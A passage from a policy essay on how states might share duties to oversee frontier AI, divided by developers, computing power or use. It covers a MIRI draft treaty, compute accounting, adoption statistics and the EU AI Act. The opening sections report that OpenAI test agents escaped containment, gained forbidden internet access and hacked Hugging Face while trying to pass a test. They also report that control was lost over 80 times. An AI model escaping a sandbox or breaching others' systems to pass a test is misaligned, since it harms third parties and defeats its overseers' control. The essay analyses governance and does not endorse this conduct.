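In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. They escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

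OpenAI's account also shows how long a problem can stay inside a company. A team there noticed in late May that agents were gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then quarantined the model and delayed some of its training runs.

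This model was not on sale, so no foreign regulator could have found it by examining products on the market. SB 53's requirement to publish a report before release would not have applied either. An inspector with access to OpenAI's test records might have noticed the warning signs in May, and only an American authority could have sent one without the company's consent.

California acted after the damage was done. It opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. It sued on 16 November, and in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the same office accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

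According to the complaint, OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It added that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If they are true, even a host with subpoena powers can struggle to learn what happens inside a laboratory, and regular inspections would be more useful than demands for documents after an accident.

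California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. It is relying on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. A judge could count violations in different ways, but if each of 80 losses of control counted as one, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, so the order to change practices would matter much more.

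Other governments had some power. Fifteen American states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But those states share a legal system and a market with California. Switzerland could have asked the same questions, but would have had much less leverage if OpenAI had refused.

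### Developers that move and models that leave

A developer that dislikes its host's rules can move, and a government that fears losing it has a reason to keep the rules weak. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general obtained a commitment that the company would stay in the state, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office. But the attorney general had a say in the restructuring because OpenAI began as a charity, and most governments would not have that power over an ordinary company.

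New York's approach gives developers less reason to leave, because a developer that moved to Abu Dhabi would still have to comply if it offered its models in New York. The approach doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally in Abu Dhabi, so hosts would need similar minimum rules to ensure that developers gained little by moving. If governments also used the count to divide a common fund, they could average it over several years so that a host could not shed its share as soon as a company left.

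Downloadable models create a different problem. Once a company publishes one, anyone with suitable computers can run it in any country, and the state where the company is based cannot recall the copies. Hugging Face used a Chinese model on its own computers to respond to the July break-in, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). This use was beneficial, but China would have had no more control over a harmful one.

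OpenAI expects that other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those behind the break-in. A host state can best protect people from such a model before it is published, when the state can still require tests or forbid the release. Its duty is therefore more urgent but lasts for less time. After publication, other states have to protect their own hospitals and power grids, but a criterion based only on where developers are located assigns them none of that work.

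### States without developers

On the 2025 count, Switzerland and the Netherlands would owe nothing. Exempting them from inspections is reasonable, since a country with no frontier laboratory has none to inspect. Exempting them from a research fund is harder to defend, because the Swiss would benefit from safer AI as much as anyone and can afford to contribute. The exemption also fits badly with the climate judgment, which requires every state to do its part.

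Even with a zero share, Switzerland still needs some rules. A foreign laboratory could turn its Zurich office into a centre for training frontier models before the Swiss parliament could pass a law. Switzerland would be safer if it already had basic powers to inspect and halt such work.

### Hosts outside the Convention

The legal basis for this criterion is strongest in states that host few developers. The United States and China, which produced 80 of the 95 notable models, are not parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Of the places in Stanford HAI's chart, only the United Kingdom and France are parties, and together they produced two models. The European Court of Human Rights can require those two governments to regulate their developers, but it has no authority over the United States or China.

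The headquarters test would extend the Court's reach somewhat. If Google's 12 models counted as British, Convention states would have hosted up to 14 of the 95, or about 15 per cent. Someone living in Britain could then argue that the British government must supervise Google DeepMind's London laboratory. Britain would owe this duty to people within its jurisdiction, but careful supervision would also protect people elsewhere.

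For the main host states, the United States and China, the duty would have to rest on the customary rules on the right to life and cross-border harm, or on a treaty other than the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but has not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. China has signed the Covenant but not ratified it. A Swiss resident who thought either country was failing to oversee its AI laboratories could ask the Swiss government to raise the matter, but could not bring a case against that country at the European Court of Human Rights.

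## Sharing duties by computing power

Another way to divide AI duties is to give each state a share in proportion to its computing power, much as climate negotiators might divide a duty by emissions. One reason to use computing power is that a building full of chips is hard to hide, whereas a company can move its headquarters on paper.

Like emissions, compute is physical, and officials can count it in a standard unit. Large data centres take up so much space and power that intelligence agencies could probably find any with 10,000 or more leading chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

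Compute is also concentrated in few countries. A study of AI compute sovereignty by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, reposted in China as *人工智能计算主权*, looked at nine cloud companies that together have about 70 per cent of the market for rented computing power. They had 225 groups of large data centres, and 132 of these had AI chips. The 132 were in 33 countries, of which only 24 had hardware for training models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

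The comparison with emissions fails in one important respect, because the harm from computing power depends on how it is used. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whatever produced it, but the same chips can forecast the weather or train a model that breaks into hospital computers.

### Measuring compute

Training a model consists of an enormous amount of arithmetic. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the total:

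training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's internal numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

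An inspector who knows nothing about the model can estimate the total from the hardware instead:

training operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × time

The H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, can do about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision often used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in about a month. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up a country's hardware. This total measures the capacity of the country's data centres rather than the computing used in a training run, which is measured in operations.

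Current laws set thresholds by the number of computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft, unless the developer persuades the European Commission that the model poses no such risk. California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ operations. Apertus is below both thresholds.

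*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes such a threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. The laws place duties on developers, so they do not specify how much work each state must do.

### One data centre and five answers

Before governments can divide a duty by compute, they have to decide which state the compute belongs to. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish the country where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it and the nationality of the company that sells the chips. The supply chain goes back further, to the factory that makes the chips and the firm that makes the factory's machines.

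A data centre in Abu Dhabi with 1 per cent of the world's AI compute would hold roughly 440,000 H100-equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that 12 million H100-equivalents were about 27 per cent of the world's total in July 2026, which puts the total near 44 million.

An Emirati firm owns the building, but an American company owns the chips and decides what they do. Nvidia designed the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made them using machines from ASML, a Dutch company. A Swiss bank rents some of the capacity. The 1 per cent could then belong to any of four states:

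| What decides | State that receives the 1 per cent | What that state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | United Arab Emirates | Inspect the building or cut off its power |
| Ownership of the chips | United States | Order the company to stop or hand over its records |
| Chip designer | United States | Block further exports |
| Chip factory | Taiwan | Track new chips or halt their sale |
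| Maker of the factory's machines | Netherlands | Refuse export licences for more machines |

Switzerland's share is zero in every row, although its bank is a customer. Only a rule based on use would give it one.

Assigning the duty by where the chips are located resembles territorial accounting of emissions, and it gives the duty to the state that can act fastest. But Emirati inspectors at an American company's data center might see only the machines, because the people who know what the chips are doing work in California. The United States could demand that information, since American law can compel American companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

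Ownership has a different weakness, which is that a chip's owner may not be its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use computers that belong to others. If the American company in the example sold its chips to the Emirati firm and rented them back, the 1 per cent would move to the United Arab Emirates while the same engineers ran the same programs. It would be better to ask who controls the chips, meaning who decides what runs on them, but governments would have to read confidential contracts to find out.

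### The states that supply the chips

Counting by supply changes the shares far more. Stanford HAI points out that almost all the world's AI compute comes from a single chip manufacturer in Taiwan, so Taiwan would be responsible for nearly every data centre. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, so the Netherlands would have a similar share. Together the two shares come to nearly 200 per cent. Governments would have to either count each stage of production separately or divide responsibility for each chip among the states that helped to make it, and there is no obvious formula for doing that.

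These states have great power over future chips but little over existing ones. TSMC cannot switch off a chip in Abu Dhabi, and a chip factory can keep using an ASML machine for many years. China is also trying to do without foreign suppliers, though Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

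Sharing the duty by supply is still legally interesting, because it would give a large share to the Netherlands, which the European Court of Human Rights can bind. The Dutch government already decides whether ASML may export its most advanced chipmaking machines. A Dutch resident could argue, by analogy with the Court's ruling on Norway's exported oil and gas, that the government must assess the danger from AI before it licenses the export of a machine that will make AI chips for years.

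The argument would be hard to win, because burning oil always releases carbon dioxide, whereas a chipmaking machine leads to a catastrophe only if several other people later make bad decisions. But the demand is only for an assessment, and the authorities already examine these exports for military risks.

### Who has the world's AI compute

The best recent figures come from customs records, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before exporting them. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate, based on these records, that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share was about 10 per cent by computing power but 18 per cent by number of chips, because it relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would therefore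 nearly double China's share of the duty.

Earlier estimates are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected public information on about 500 large systems and found that, in March 2025, 75 per cent of their computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. *Compute Power by Geography* (Visuals for Humans), which uses 482 systems from the same project, gives 77.6 per cent for the United States and 10.8 per cent for China.

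Figures for smaller countries are much less reliable:

| State | Share of AI compute by location | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Customs records since 2022 |
| China | About 10% | Customs records since 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Probably under 5% | Inferred from an estimate for Europe |
| Netherlands | Probably under 5% | Inferred from an estimate for Europe |
| Switzerland | At least 0.02%, probably far under 5% | One public supercomputer; the estimate for Europe |
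| United Arab Emirates | Unknown, but under 18% | What the United States and China leave |

The European limit comes from Fabrice Pothier, head of the consultancy Rasmussen Global, who put Europe's share at barely 5 per cent in EconoTimes' *Europe Accounts for Barely 5% of What Is Available, Pothier Says* (2026). It applies to Britain and Switzerland only if he counted them as part of Europe. The Swiss figure is a minimum because it counts only Alps, the public supercomputer in Lugano on which researchers trained Apertus, and Switzerland also has private data centres. Alps has about 10,750 chips of the H100 generation.

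The collection of large systems cannot fill these gaps, because it covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues think it is broadly representative. That seems reasonable for the United States, which has hundreds of data centres, but not for a country with one or two. Suppose a country has a single data centre with 0.1 per cent of the world's compute, and the collection covers 15 per cent. The country's share would appear to be 0.67 per cent (0.1 ÷ 15) if the collection includes that data centre, and zero if it does not. A separate problem is that *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) makes the Chinese entries anonymous and rounds their numbers.

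Some published rankings also count computing power that companies have announced but not yet built. Voronoi ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with more than 23 million H100-equivalents. But the world had only a little over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the ranking presumably includes unfinished data centres. A government asked to contribute on the basis of this number would have good reason to refuse.

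Counting AI compute by owner rather than location makes little difference for the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The total American share is higher because other American firms also own chips. The choice could matter a great deal for the United Arab Emirates, because American companies may own much of the compute in its data centres.

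### Europe's plan for 15 per cent

On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the European Union's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030 (Cuomo, 2026, *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030*). The plan is not binding, according to *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (The News International, 2026). A group that included the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had proposed the same target in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*).

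The target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI compute from 5 to 15 per cent is very ambitious. The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued for four years, the world would have almost 120 times as much compute as now, and Europe would need more than 350 times what it has now to reach 15 per cent.

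If Europe succeeded, its duty would triple under a rule based on location. The EU is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the human rights duty would fall on the member states where the data centres were. Under a rule based on ownership, Europe's duty would increase only if European companies owned the chips. If Microsoft built the data centres, the extra share would go to the United States. Under a rule based on supply, Europe's duty would not change unless Europe also made more chips.

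The duty to inspect should grow with computing power, because a country with more data centres has more to inspect and more power to stop a dangerous training run. The case for dividing shared costs this way is weaker. If Europe tripled its share of computing power, its part of the imaginary $90 million programme to detect dangerous AI capabilities would rise from $4.5 million to $13.5 million. The increase is tiny compared with the cost of the data centres, so it would hardly discourage anyone from building them. But Europe's plan to expand its computing power is mainly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and other industries, so tripling its share this way would not necessarily triple its contribution to catastrophic risk.

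### A draft treaty that counts operations

Scher and colleagues show what a treaty based on compute could look like. Their aim is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Each party would have to apply the same limits to anyone training a model within its jurisdiction:

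| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The treaty would ban using more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed before the treaty. The treaty's technical body could change the limits and make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the United States or China could veto its decisions.

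Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft also limits the number of chips outside their view. Any connected group more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s working efficiently take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so few people would try to break the ban with an undeclared group that small. Each state would have to find and register its larger groups of chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

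The draft gives no state a percentage, but states with more computing power would still have more work to do. The United States would have by far the most chips to find and guard. Switzerland would have to declare its Alps supercomputer and admit inspectors. It also could not train a model like Apertus again without an exemption, because training Apertus took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than six times the limit.

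States in the supply chain would have their own duties. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Every member of the treaty's executive council would have to approve exports of chipmaking machines. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, so either could stop ASML from selling a machine to another country in the coalition. Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power, under which it accepts international inspections without having joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

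The draft does not divide costs by compute. Members of the executive council would fund the regular budget on a scale they set themselves, so at first the United States and China would pay for everything. They would also have most of the power, so other governments might prefer to pay something and have a vote.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty does not exist. Miotti and Wasil had already proposed a worldwide limit in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), with a yearly meeting in Geneva to review it. Treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than laws do, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The ban in Scher and colleagues' draft starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

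### How closely compute follows danger

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how many operations its training takes. They limit operations because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Much of the progress in AI so far has come from larger training runs, but the connection between operations and abilities is loose and probably weakening.

Training is becoming more efficient. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, well below the EU's threshold and also below the threshold for the draft treaty's ban. Some advances come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the operations needed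 by a factor of about seven on its own.

Governments can lower the threshold as training methods improve, but each reduction extends the rules to more and smaller data centres, and eventually to ordinary computers. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, a far more intrusive duty than counting chips.

A developer can also copy a strong model's abilities into a small one by training the small model to imitate the strong model's answers to many questions, a process known as distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using about 800,000 examples to improve smaller models that others had published. Scher and colleagues put R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them with a model of 32 billion parameters would take about 8 × 10²⁰ operations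 (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion), some 5,000 times fewer. The copy isn't as good as the original, and the small model had already taken a lot of computing power to train. But distillation, which adds much of the reasoning ability, would need no approval even under the draft treaty.

Large amounts of compute can also be fairly harmless. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, although their share could grow a great deal within a few years. Other companies use AI chips to choose advertisements, recommend videos or run models that are years old. A country full of data centres doing this kind of work would have a large share of the world's compute but might contribute very little to catastrophic risk.

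Stages other than training are dangerous too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that counted only training operations would have missed the activity that caused the harm. The draft treaty focuses on training because training is easier to recognise, and Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring how people use existing models will become harder as the models improve.

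### Lowering a share without lowering the danger

A state could reduce its share without making anyone safer. It could encourage its companies to put their next data centre in Abu Dhabi and operate it from home. If shares depended on who owned the chips, the companies could sell them to a foreign subsidiary. Companies could also split one training run across data centres in several countries, which Pilz and colleagues expect to become more common as single sites run short of power. The draft treaty does forbid owners to split up groups of chips to get below the limit of 16.

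A state's share of the world's compute can also fall without anyone trying to reduce it. If Europe triples its share, the American share will probably shrink, even if American companies are building faster than ever. Basing each state's duty on the amount of compute it has, rather than on its percentage of the world's total, avoids this problem.

Sharing duties by computing power can penalise caution. Testing a model thoroughly before release takes compute, and so does using AI to find security flaws before criminals do. If the United States required twice as much testing, its share of the duty would rise. Governments could fix this by excluding compute used for safety work and counting only training runs above a threshold. But developers would then have a reason to classify as much work as possible as testing, and inspectors would have to look inside data centres to check.

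Human rights law gives a state little reason to manipulate its share of the world's compute to reduce its duty. A government that closed a weather-forecasting centre but left its only frontier laboratory uninspected would have a smaller share, but would still have neglected a measure with a real prospect of reducing the harm.

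## Sharing duties by use, including imported AI services

Switzerland has no leading AI developer and few AI chips, so it would owe very little if states divided their duties by developers or computing power. But about two in five of its working-age people use generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, and the most capable systems all come from other countries. If states divided duties by use, Switzerland would owe a share for the AI services it imports. This argument also relies on an analogy, here with consumption accounting, which gives Switzerland a share of the emissions from making its imported goods.

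### Consumption accounting for AI

The AI counterpart of consumption accounting is a simple sum:

AI used in a state = AI supplied there by domestic firms + AI services imported

What domestic firms sell to foreign customers is left out, because it counts towards the customers' countries.

Suppose an insurer in Zurich pays a Swiss software firm 100 francs for an assistant that reads claims, and the firm pays 60 of them to a Californian company whose model does most of the processing. Swiss use is then 100 francs, of which 40 are domestic and 60 imported. If the firm sells the same assistant to a German insurer, all 100 francs count as German use. Trade statistics would not always show correctly where imports come from. If the Californian company billed its European customers through an Irish subsidiary, for example, the 60 francs would look like an import from Ireland.

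Francs are only one possible unit, and every unit leaves something out:

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who used AI at least once in a period | How much they used it, and software that uses AI without a person |
| Spending | Payments for AI services | Free services and downloaded models |
| Queries | Requests sent to a model | The difference between a recipe and hours of work by an AI agent |
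| Serving compute | Operations spent on answering requests | What the answers were for, and use on customers' own computers |

Serving compute is the measure of use most like a tonne of carbon dioxide, because it is a physical quantity. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so a 1,000-token answer from the larger version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations (2 × 70 billion × 1,000). But only the companies that run the models have records of this compute, and they would have to work out which country each customer was in.

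Governments can collect figures on spending more easily, by asking firms. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers how much firms spend on AI, how often they use it and how many of their staff use it.

Downloaded models are a growing gap in all these records, since a company that runs one on its own computers need not tell anyone. The best are only a few months behind the models that companies do not release for download, according to a Microsoft report that Netzwoche's *Schweiz liegt bei KI-Nutzung über globalem Durchschnitt* (2026) summarises, so their quality is no longer a reason to ignore them.

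### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly compares countries by the estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. According to its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft starts with the share of computer users who use AI, then adjusts for how many people have a computer and how much people use phones instead. The raw data come from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026).

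The Swiss and Emirati rates below are from Netzwoche, and the American rate is from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The British and Dutch rates are from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the much older Chinese rate is from Campus Technology. The last two columns are rough estimates, made by multiplying each rate by the country's working-age population (about 220 million in the United States and 5.9 million in Switzerland) and comparing the result with about a billion users worldwide.

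| Country | Working-age people using AI | Period | Users | Share of the world's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33.0% | Second quarter of 2026 | 73 million | 7% |
| China | 15.4% | First half of 2025 | 150 million | 15% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | First quarter of 2026 | 18 million | 1.8% |
| Netherlands | 42.1% | First quarter of 2026 | 5 million | 0.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | 7 million | 0.7% |
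| Switzerland | 39.1% | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.3 million | 0.2% |

The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute but only about 7 per cent of its users. Dividing the duty by users instead of compute would reduce the American share more than any other change of criterion.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. An official count in Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) put the country's users at more than 700 million by the end of June 2026, which is over half its population and nearly five times the number that Microsoft's rate implies for a year earlier. Some of the difference must be growth, and the official count includes people over 64. Microsoft also has less data on what people do in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Replacing Microsoft's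 figure with the official count would raise China's share of the world's users from 15 to about 45 per cent and lower the American share to about 5 per cent.

Estimates of AI use in Switzerland also depend on the definition. *KI setzt ihren Siegeszug fort* (2026) reported that four in five people in the country used AI services. A month later, the same trade magazine reported Microsoft's figure of 39.1 per cent.

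Part of the problem is that each company has data mainly on its own users. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude in February 2026, and 1.6 per cent of them came from Australia. The United States and Switzerland both used Claude more per working-age person than Australia did. The United States has about 12.5 times as many working-age people as Australia, so it must have accounted for at least 20 per cent of the conversations, nearly three times its share of users in Microsoft's figures. By the same reasoning, Switzerland accounted for at least 0.5 per cent.

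The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the highest total use of Claude in November 2025, according to Anthropic (2026). China is missing because Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so a treaty that relied on Anthropic's records would exempt the country that probably has the most AI users in the world. The records still cover only one company's customers, although they have become more detailed because Anthropic now samples conversations every day instead of taking one week at a time (Anthropic, *Economic Index June 2026 report*, 2026).

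### Demand and benefit

One argument for giving users' states a share of the duty is that users help pay for AI development. When a Zurich bank subscribes to a Californian company's model, part of the fee goes towards researchers and chips for the next one. Investors provide money too, but they expect to earn it back from customers, many of them abroad, so foreign demand also supports development indirectly. Since Swiss customers help finance frontier AI, it would be odd for Switzerland to treat the resulting danger as a purely American problem.

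Another argument is that users benefit from AI, and it seems fair that those who gain from a risky activity should pay more towards making it safe. A hospital in Zurich that uses AI to save its doctors an hour a day gains from a technology that could also harm people in countries where hardly anyone uses it. Countries that use AI more also tend to be better able to pay, since Anthropic found that income per person explains much of the difference in adoption between countries.

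Counting users, however, would put most of the duty on poorer countries. IT之家 reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 28.8 per cent of working-age people used AI in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries that usually includes China. The worldwide rate of 18.8 per cent implies that about four-fifths of working-age people, and more than two-thirds of AI users, live in the South. Counting users would also ignore how much each person uses AI. Someone in Kenya who asks a free chatbot one question a month would add as much to their country's share as a programmer in Zurich who runs several AI agents all day.

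Sharing duties by use is hard to reconcile with common but differentiated responsibilities, under which richer countries do more. Dividing the duty by spending on AI services would help, since people in rich countries buy more of the expensive ones. Governments could also exempt a basic amount of use per person.

Both arguments work better for dividing costs than for dividing supervision. If states split the imaginary $90 million detection programme by number of users, the United States would pay about $6.6 million, about a tenth of what it would pay under a division by compute, and Switzerland would pay about $200,000. But having more users would not give Swiss inspectors access to a Californian laboratory.

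### Why a query is unlike a steel beam

A steelworks releases carbon dioxide when it makes a beam for export to Zurich, and making each additional beam releases roughly the same amount. An AI developer, by contrast, trains a model once, and customers can then use it any number of times. Training Apertus took about as many operations as generating 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, so one more answer adds almost nothing to the total.

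If the Swiss stopped using a model, the model and any danger it posed would remain. Accounting that assigns each answer a small share of the model's training would only shift the Swiss share to the remaining users.

An extra query could add to future risk by helping to pay for the next model, though one small country's demand probably has little effect. If a developer's revenue were distributed across countries in the same way as conversations with Claude, losing Switzerland might cost it 0.5 per cent of that revenue or a little more, which is unlikely to stop a training run. The Swiss government made a similar argument about its emissions, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected it. The cases differ because every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, whereas a developer that loses a few customers may carry on as planned.

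Small effects can still add up, however. If losing a tenth of its revenue would make a company postpone a dangerous model, 20 countries of Switzerland's size could together cause that delay, and none of them could say that its own customers were irrelevant. The demand argument is therefore much stronger for a large market such as the European Union, or for many states acting together, than for Switzerland alone.

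Some dangers arise without any foreign customers. OpenAI was testing the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and never meant to release it. Consumption accounting could count a developer's internal use as use in its own country, which seems right. But the United States would then owe the duty because the developer is based there, and counting Swiss or British users would not change that.

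The criterion works less well for exporters than for importers. A state whose laboratories built dangerous models only for export would have no share of the duty, because all the use would take place elsewhere.

The number of users in a country is also a poor guide to misuse. A country where ten million people ask AI for recipes may add less risk than one where a single criminal group uses it to write malware.

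### Where 272 experts placed the responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 272 experts said in late 2025 about who should deal with the risks from AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, the panel considered 24 risks and seven kinds of actor, and scored each actor's responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

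Responsibility had three parts in this study. Obligation is how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk, capability is how far it has the skills and resources to do so, and causal influence is how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm.

The experts gave users, and other people whom AI affects, at most moderate responsibility, though they considered these groups the most vulnerable. They gave developers of general-purpose models the most responsibility, with median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also mostly scored 4 or 5. Companies that supply computing power and data scored comparatively low, which is also some evidence against dividing duties by compute.

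Saeri and colleagues think that users would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms. Their results count against making individual users responsible, but much less against giving duties to the states where users live, because the panel rated kinds of actor rather than countries. The Swiss government, for example, belongs to the group of governments and regulators, which the experts rated highly. A person in Bern cannot make a Californian company test its model, but a government can refuse to let the company sell it.

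The study also provides little evidence for or against the argument from benefit, because its definition of responsibility leaves out who gains from AI and who can afford to pay. Each score combines obligation, capability and causal influence, so it is unclear whether users scored low because they do little to cause the harm or because they can do little to prevent it.

One of the study's explanations for the danger supports a role for users' states. A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the cost and may lose business to its rivals, while society as a whole benefits. Customers' governments can reduce this disadvantage by setting the same conditions for every company that sells to those customers.

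### What a user's state can demand

The European Union's AI Act already applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. A developer from outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documents and deals with the authorities. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer has the same extra duties as a European one.

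These duties began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

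The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, which weakens it as a protection against catastrophic risk. If a Californian company kept a dangerous experimental model inside its own laboratory, the EU would have little power to intervene through its control over sales.

A single country can also sometimes get a company to change its service. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information and an age check. These changes were easy to make, but a company that had to delay a model for six months of testing might prefer to lose its Italian customers. The authority also acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, but people in Italy could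 still download DeepSeek's models and run them on their own computers.

Switzerland has less than a sixth of Italy's population, so a threat to close its market would put less pressure on developers. Its best option may be to copy the EU's conditions. Developers could then meet both sets of conditions with much the same tests and documents, and would have little reason to leave the Swiss market.

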